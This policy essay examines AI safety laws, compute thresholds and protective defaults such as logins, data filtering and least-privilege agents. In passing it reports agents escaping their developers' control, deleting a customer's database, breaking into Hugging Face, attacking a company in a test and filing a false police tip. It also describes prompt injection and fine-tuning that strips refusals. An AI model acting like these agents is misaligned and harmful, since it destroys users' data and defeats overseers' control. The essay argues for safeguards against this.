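In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by not keeping its own promises. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised in a framework published in May to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

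OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and given Astra that policy's highest rating for hacking ability. According to OpenAI, the new framework only explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements.

That answer is reasonable for hacking, because readers could find the result under a different label, but it is weak for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not assess. OpenAI seems to have broken its own framework if it never assessed loss of control, and if it did, it should have published a summary by the time it released Astra. The omission is hard to dismiss as a technicality, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents only two months before the release.

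The complaint had led to no publicly known penalty by early December. Only the attorney general can seek one. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions that the office is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. But the title page of the attorney general's November complaint against OpenAI does not cite SB 53. It is still unclear whether a court would hold OpenAI to its tiers.

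### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature originally passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard close to the one in negligence law. Amendments replaced that ban with duties modelled on SB 53. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

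Illinois has also enacted such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice had become law. These laws can make the least careful companies behave more like the others, but they do little about precautions that the whole industry neglects.

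The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires testing. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The model's provider must then evaluate it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

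The Act seems to influence companies' policies outside Europe too. The four risk areas in OpenAI's framework match those in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and DeepSeek's December policy covers nearly the same four.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU's duties apply to a model's provider, normally the company that trained it. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

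A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

so the threshold for a fine-tuner is 1.2 × 10²⁵. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of its own documents uses

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

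which is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. To become a provider, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues, however, severely weakened a model's refusals with only 100 harmless examples.

The Commission had a sensible reason to set the threshold so high. Full documentation would be a heavy burden on a company that had only fine-tuned a model to use its product names. But the amount of computing power used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether the model's safeguards still work. A lighter duty to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning would suit the risk better.

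### Who escapes these laws

| Developer or user | SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, testing a research model it will never sell | Applies if the model is above 10²⁶ operations | Probably do not apply |
| A start-up that publishes a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Does not apply | Apply, including the duty to test |
| A typical fine-tuner | Does not apply | Do not apply |
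| PocketOS, using an agent built on someone else's model | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| The makers of Evo 2 | Does not apply | Do not apply |

SB 53 does not cover fine-tuners because it applies only to developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered some fine-tuned models, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

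Most biological tools fall outside these laws because they are far below the compute thresholds, and a model that reads and writes only DNA may not be general enough to be covered, however large it is. Deployers have some duties under other parts of the EU Act, but mainly when they use AI for purposes that it classes as high-risk, which include hiring and credit scoring but not managing car rentals.

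The gaps for open-weight models and biological tools matter more than the gap for deployers, because those releases are permanent. California's legislators recognized part of this problem when they wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation.

### The trouble with 10²⁶

Even a leading lab can release a model that is below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that cites a clarification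 on X. SB 53's broad method of counting therefore does not bring these models above the threshold.

Kaplan did not list the models, but Vladimir Nesov guessed in a reply to the post that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10²⁶ and that the Mythos and Fable models were above it. If Nesov is right, the models below that threshold include Opus 4.6, which deleted PocketOS's database, and Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company during one of Anthropic's tests.

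Anthropic would still be a frontier developer because of its larger models, and its safety staff would still have whistleblower protection. But SB 53 requires developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents only for models above the threshold. For other models, it only encourages them to report incidents. Anthropic publishes model cards anyway, but a less careful company might not.

The problem will grow as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2027 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2028, which is below even the EU's threshold.

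Computing power still has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas a test of dangerous abilities requires a finished model. A careless developer could also escape a threshold based on test results by never running the tests. Kaplan discusses another possible measure, how well a model predicts text after its initial training, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed as a basis for limits on AI development. But that measure does not reflect reinforcement learning, through which models learn many of the skills that make agents dangerous.

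The best solution is probably to keep the compute threshold and add a second test for models below it. California could apply SB 53's duties to any model that performs about as well as models above the threshold, whether the developer or a government tester discovers this. The European Commission can already designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027. Even Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which favours limited regulation, argues that the law's value depends partly on updating what counts as "frontier".

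### Federal disclosure and audits

The federal government has relied mostly on agreements with companies. In October 2026, the White House instructed companies to disclose incidents immediately, including near misses that SB 53 leaves out. Congress has not put this instruction into law, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that kept an incident secret.

On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors should check.

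OpenAI already had responders on call when the Hugging Face break-in happened, so an internal team would not have been enough to prevent it. An outside auditor might have helped by asking whether the company's monitors ran on its most dangerous tests. How much such audits help depends largely on whether anyone outside sees the answers. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the federal safety process were confidential.

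The new commitments are voluntary and cover only six large companies. Like SB 53, they leave out small labs, fine-tuners and academic groups.

### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025 and could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as governments and regulators. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable.

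This supports laws that start with developers, who can take precautions that the public can't. It doesn't rule out duties for deployers and fine-tuners. The study defined responsibility partly by who can address a risk, and only PocketOS could have limited what its agent was able to read. The panel also included many people who work on AI governance, who may be more inclined than others to see a role for regulators.

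The study is better evidence of whom experts would hold responsible than of how likely a catastrophe is. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no further precautions, and the other six more than 5%. Catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far higher threshold than SB 53's. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or 89%. The risks overlap, so the ratings do not imply a figure that high. The individual ratings may also be too high, because people tend to overestimate small probabilities when they judge them one at a time.

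### Small firms, paperwork and inexpert regulators

The common warning that AI regulation will crush small companies is a weak objection to SB 53, because the law covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching that threshold would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A company with that much to spend on training can also afford to publish a report. The objection would be much stronger if California extended all of SB 53's duties to start-ups and universities. Small developers should have smaller duties, such as a brief risk assessment before release, with full testing only if the assessment finds a serious danger.

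A more serious objection is that companies will produce documents without becoming more careful. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that model cards often omit basic details of how developers tested for dangerous capabilities. They proposed a standard that would have developers state, for example, how many questions they asked, which safeguards were on, and what result would have shown that the model was dangerous. But better reporting cannot fix a bad test. CrowdStrike could truthfully have reported that its new rule type had passed 12 automated tests, none of which could have found the fault.

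Even so, the paperwork has some value. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had published a framework that outsiders could compare with its model cards. Where developers have no duty to publish, they can stay silent, as Chinese companies did about the safety of most models SemiAnalysis reviewed. AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing particular benchmarks into law, but a rule requiring companies to monitor agents during dangerous tests would not go out of date so quickly.

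Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge what companies send them. California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) supports SB 53's approach but concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and still has to work out how to sort incident reports by urgency. A broader definition of an incident would increase the number of reports, since OpenAI alone reportedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

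Governments can build this expertise. The British and American AI institutes published preliminary findings on Kimi K3's hacking abilities a week after its launch. California is also preparing to use private assessors. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law on certifying independent organisations that review AI models, and another that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) linked these steps to agents that had defeated companies' security measures and to people who had apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI. An auditor that depends on a lab for repeat business still has a reason to be lenient. The state could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor itself and charging the lab for the audit.

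## Protections that are on by default

Protective defaults can reach the fine-tuners, deployers and academic groups that these laws leave out. A careless developer who never changes the default settings will keep the protection, even without knowing about the danger it prevents. Defaults are also efficient because many developers depend on a few suppliers, so one change by a software maker or cloud company can protect thousands of customers.

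### MongoDB's open databases

MongoDB, a program that companies use to store data, provides the best evidence that defaults matter. For years, many copies accepted connections from any computer on the internet without a password. This was convenient for a developer trying the program on a laptop but dangerous on a public server. The Register's *Misconfigured Big Data apps are leaking data like sieves* (2015) reported that the Swiss security firm BinaryEdge had found data exposed on more than 39,000 MongoDB databases.

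About a year and a half later, criminals began deleting the contents of such databases and leaving notes demanding bitcoin. On 10 January 2017, KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that more than 52,000 MongoDB databases were publicly accessible and that attackers had erased at least 29,000. Hardly anyone who paid got their data back, partly because rival gangs kept replacing one another's notes. At the end of the month, Rapid7's *the ransomware chronicles a devops survival guide* (2017) put the number of servers at about 56,000, half of them held to ransom, and attributed the problem to "wide open" default settings.

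MongoDB had already fixed part of the problem. Since version 2.6, its official packages for the main Linux families had accepted connections only from the same machine. Version 3.6, released at the end of 2017, extended this default to every copy, but still did not require a password. Eliot Horowitz, the company's chief technology officer, admitted in TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) that MongoDB could not help users who opened the network and left authentication off. However, users now had to change a setting to expose their databases to other machines.

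By January 2026, far fewer databases were open. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back*, found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet, but only about 3,100 let anyone in. Attackers had wiped 1,416 of those, about a twentieth of the number in early 2017. The 2017 and 2026 counts used different methods, and the new default was not the only possible cause of the drop. The attacks also frightened administrators, and many companies moved to hosted databases that someone else secures. But the default probably explains much of the improvement, because it protects even people who never heard about the attacks.

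Some of the remaining danger comes from people who copy other people's settings. Morag found 763 container images (ready-made packages of software and settings) that opened MongoDB to every network address. Most had few users, but two widely used projects with the same flaw had more than 15,000 downloads each.

### AI servers without a login

Many people who run their own AI models now leave them open in the same way. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, has no built-in login. Installed directly on a computer, it accepts requests only from that computer, which is the default MongoDB eventually chose. But *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) reports that the standard recipe for Ollama's official container image opens it to every address, and that tutorials routinely tell people to make the same change by hand.

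Published counts of exposed Ollama servers differ more than tenfold, mostly because they measure different things. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet almost every day for a year and added up all the servers they found. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* also gave a cumulative count, covering many months, while LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gave a current total. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, sampled web addresses with names that suggested AI and sent "Hello" to each Ollama server.

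| Survey | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses that responded on 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues | Addresses that responded at least once in a year | 152,137 |
| SentinelLABS | Hosts seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | Servers with no login in February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Marr | Servers that replied without a login, out of more than 5,200 | 1,652 |

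The number exposed at any one time was therefore probably between 12,000 and 16,000. The daily count in the year-long study began at 10,473, so the number is also growing.

Strangers can run these models at the owner's expense and sometimes copy private ones. The danger is greater if the model can act. SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts advertised support for tool calling, but this does not show that anyone had connected tools to the models. Marr found more direct evidence on a smaller scale. Ninety-two servers running Flowise, a program for building agents, exposed their workflows to anyone, and one exposed setup included tools for writing files and running code.

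Open WebUI, a chat interface often used with Ollama, asks for a login by default. In the same survey, only 24 of more than 12,000 Open WebUI servers (0.2%) lacked a login, compared with 32% of the Ollama servers. The two programs may attract somewhat different users, but a difference this large suggests that the default matters a great deal.

According to LeakIX, users have been asking Ollama for a login since October 2023, and its maintainers have rejected working code for one. The maintainers say that people need different kinds of login and should put a separate program, a proxy, in front of Ollama. That is reasonable advice for an expert, but a beginner following a tutorial won't do it. LeakIX calls the refusal "negligence", and it has a good case about the missing safeguard, because the exposure is well known and the fix is easy. Since 2016 the database program Redis has refused outside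 connections until its owner configures them. Ollama could do the same, and an expert would need only a minute to change the setting.

Even a perfect new default would reach existing servers slowly. Xu and colleagues followed addresses running versions with five known security flaws and found that at most 2.9% had upgraded by the end of the study. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024. A new default mainly protects people who install the software after the change, so a supplier that waits until after the first disaster to change its default will leave many users unprotected for years.

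### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A login protects a careless owner from strangers, but it is useless if the owner is the dangerous person. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change all its settings, so a lasting protection has to be in the weights. One way to do this is to train the model without the dangerous material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They built a filter with two stages. The first stage searched every document for terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen", and passed about 91% of documents without further review. The second stage, a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts, classified the rest. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded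 every document the word search caught.

The filtered models scored about as low as random guessing on one of the two main tests of the removed knowledge, with no clear loss on tests of common sense, general knowledge or ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

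The milder test of ordinary fine-tuning matters more for careless developers, because it often weakens a model's refusals by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, the training also quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. It did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of those topics, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes such a model on recipes cannot accidentally restore knowledge it never had.

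Someone who wants the knowledge has several ways round the filter. One is hostile training, which took 17 hours on two chips and would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. Good training material is harder to get, since the dataset used in the attack and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, but a well-funded group could afford that. An attacker could also put the missing facts in the prompt, because the filtered models could use dangerous information supplied there. Circuit breaking helped with this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the facts. Or they could use an older, unfiltered model, so filtering protects the public mainly from what newer models could add.

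Later research has made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about a 30th. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but leading models are far larger than any in the experiment. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers can use the excluded material during training to make it harder to teach the model that material later.

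Filtering will not work for every danger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that it works for whole fields of science but not for behaviour, such as writing abusive text, or for some narrow topics. It also mentions an attempt that was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Hacking knowledge is especially difficult to filter out because defenders need much of it too. Filtering out biology would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. It is most useful in open-weight models released without biological safety tests, where it would limit the damage if the developer had missed a danger.

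Only the lab that trains the original model can install this protection, but everyone who builds on the model inherits it. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost $5,760 at $2 per chip-hour. Filtering 15 trillion tokens, 27 times as much text, would cost about $160,000, a tiny part of the budget for a model of that size. The larger drawback is that the model is less useful to scientists who need the missing knowledge, as with Evo 2.

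A careless lab can still omit the filter or use it to remove other content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the language model Beam's developers filtered out duplicates, personal data and sexual content but left filters for specific harms for later. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading labs had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or whether it worked. A developer choosing a model to build on therefore can't easily tell which models have this protection.

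### Agents that start with little access

Filtering would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong database, so that protection has to be in the systems around the agent. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended giving every program only the access it needs, and refusing access unless someone has explicitly granted it. Four defaults would apply this advice, and the caution behind it, to agents:

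| Default | Who could install it | Earlier failure it addresses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only to what the task needs | Makers of agent tools, and hosts that issue credentials | PocketOS, whose agent found a token for the whole account | Users grant full access to avoid error messages |
| Test systems that cannot reach live ones | Hosts | Replit, where one database served for both | Someone reuses a live credential in testing |
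| A person's approval before an irreversible act | Makers of agent tools | The fake murder tip that Anthropic's agent sent to the police | People approve without reading |
| Backups that the agent's credentials cannot delete | Hosts | PocketOS, which lost its own backups with its database | Nobody checks that the backups work |

The first two defaults take some setup time, and the fourth uses storage. Approval takes people's attention, which soon runs out. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that people clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. Firefox remembered each exception, so people saw fewer repeated warnings, which may explain part of the difference. An agent that takes 200 actions a day, four of them irreversible, should therefore ask for approval of only those four, because a user who is asked about all 200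 will probably stop reading the requests.

Approval also requires someone to be available to give it. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) describes business agents that start on their own when an event, such as an incoming email, triggers them. For these agents, the default should be to refuse an irreversible action or delay it until a person can review it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models most of these agents use, could train the models to ask before doing something irreversible. But a model that usually asks is weaker protection than a system that cannot proceed without approval. A better place for a common default may be the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, which 20 of the 30 agents support. Under the protocol, tools can be labeled as destructive or not, and a tool that can make changes is treated as potentially destructive if it has no label. But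 agents can ignore this information, so the makers of agent tools would still have to turn it into a request for approval.

Many suppliers have chosen the opposite defaults. Marr and colleagues examined AI programs that people host themselves and found several that had no login when first installed, ran with full control of the machine or came with fixed passwords in their setup examples. Open settings make a product easier to try, and a start-up competing for users may fear that a login screen will drive them away. The inconvenience is real, but a program can avoid most of it by generating a password during installation and showing it to the user.

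Narrow permissions also protect against some malicious people. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and takes control of a company's agent, the agent still cannot delete anything its credentials don't cover, because the company controls those limits. Narrow permissions don't stop a criminal who runs an agent on their own machine and gives it every permission it requests.

### Checks by model hosts and cloud providers

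Websites that host models could also screen them, since careless developers use the same few sites as everyone else. Hugging Face's template for model cards has a section on risks, but filling it in is optional. The site could refuse to list a model until it had passed, or at least undergone, a safety test.

Testing every model on Hugging Face would be too expensive. The site hosts more than two million, and a basic test of whether a model refuses harmful requests would cost $500 per model, or over $1 billion in total. Testing only the 500 most-downloaded models would cost $250,000, but people would already have copied those models before they were tested. A sensible compromise would be to test large new models before listing them, and small fine-tuned versions once they reach a certain number of downloads. The site could require developers to pay for testing the large models and pay for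 testing the small ones itself.

A refusal test would catch many models whose fine-tuners had weakened their safeguards without noticing, but it would not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. For the most capable models, the host would need results from a specialist evaluator. If Hugging Face had required this in July 2026, Moonshot would have had to wait for a fuller assessment of Kimi K3 before listing its weights there. The host should usually label a model that fails instead of banning it, because researchers have good reasons to study models without refusals. A ban makes more sense when the model has a dangerous ability that no public model already has.

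Chae and colleagues suggest other measures for hosts, such as requiring people to acknowledge safety information before they download a model, giving well-documented models more prominence, and removing models repeatedly linked to misuse. Prominence would probably influence careless developers the most, because they want people to find their work. Many people would click through an acknowledgement without reading it, and removing a model doesn't affect copies that people already have.

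Developers who dislike these checks could publish their models elsewhere. Chinese companies can use ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, and the French company Mistral published its first model in 2023 as a torrent, which users share with one another without a central host. But much of the software for running models downloads them from Hugging Face by default, so a developer who left would lose part of their audience. A careless developer would probably accept a test that took a few hours rather than leave, though one who wanted to spread a dangerous model would not.

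Cloud providers are better placed to protect servers than to judge models. They could block outside connections to Ollama until the customer allows them, and require a login by default in the ready-made Ollama packages some of them offer. According to Xu and colleagues, ten providers accounted for 46.7% of the exposed servers, weighted by how long each stayed online. If all ten introduced the block and 80% of their customers left it in place, the number of exposed servers would fall by about 37%, or 6,000 of the 16,059. A customer who wanted a public server would have to change one firewall rule.

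The block would not cover machines in people's homes. SentinelLABS found that about a third of the hosts it identified were on telephone and home internet networks. The block would hinder criminals who use other people's models to write spam or phishing messages, but not those who rent a server and run their own. To stop them, a provider would have to know which models its customers run, which would often mean inspecting private machines. A provider can more reasonably require safety tests for the models in its own catalogue.

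A supplier with many customers can also do a lot of damage with a bad default, or with a good one introduced carelessly. A cloud company that suddenly closed a port on every server could cut off hospitals and shops that had opened it on purpose. It should block the port on new servers first, warn the owners of existing ones, and then extend the block in stages. CrowdStrike did not release its July 2024 update in stages.
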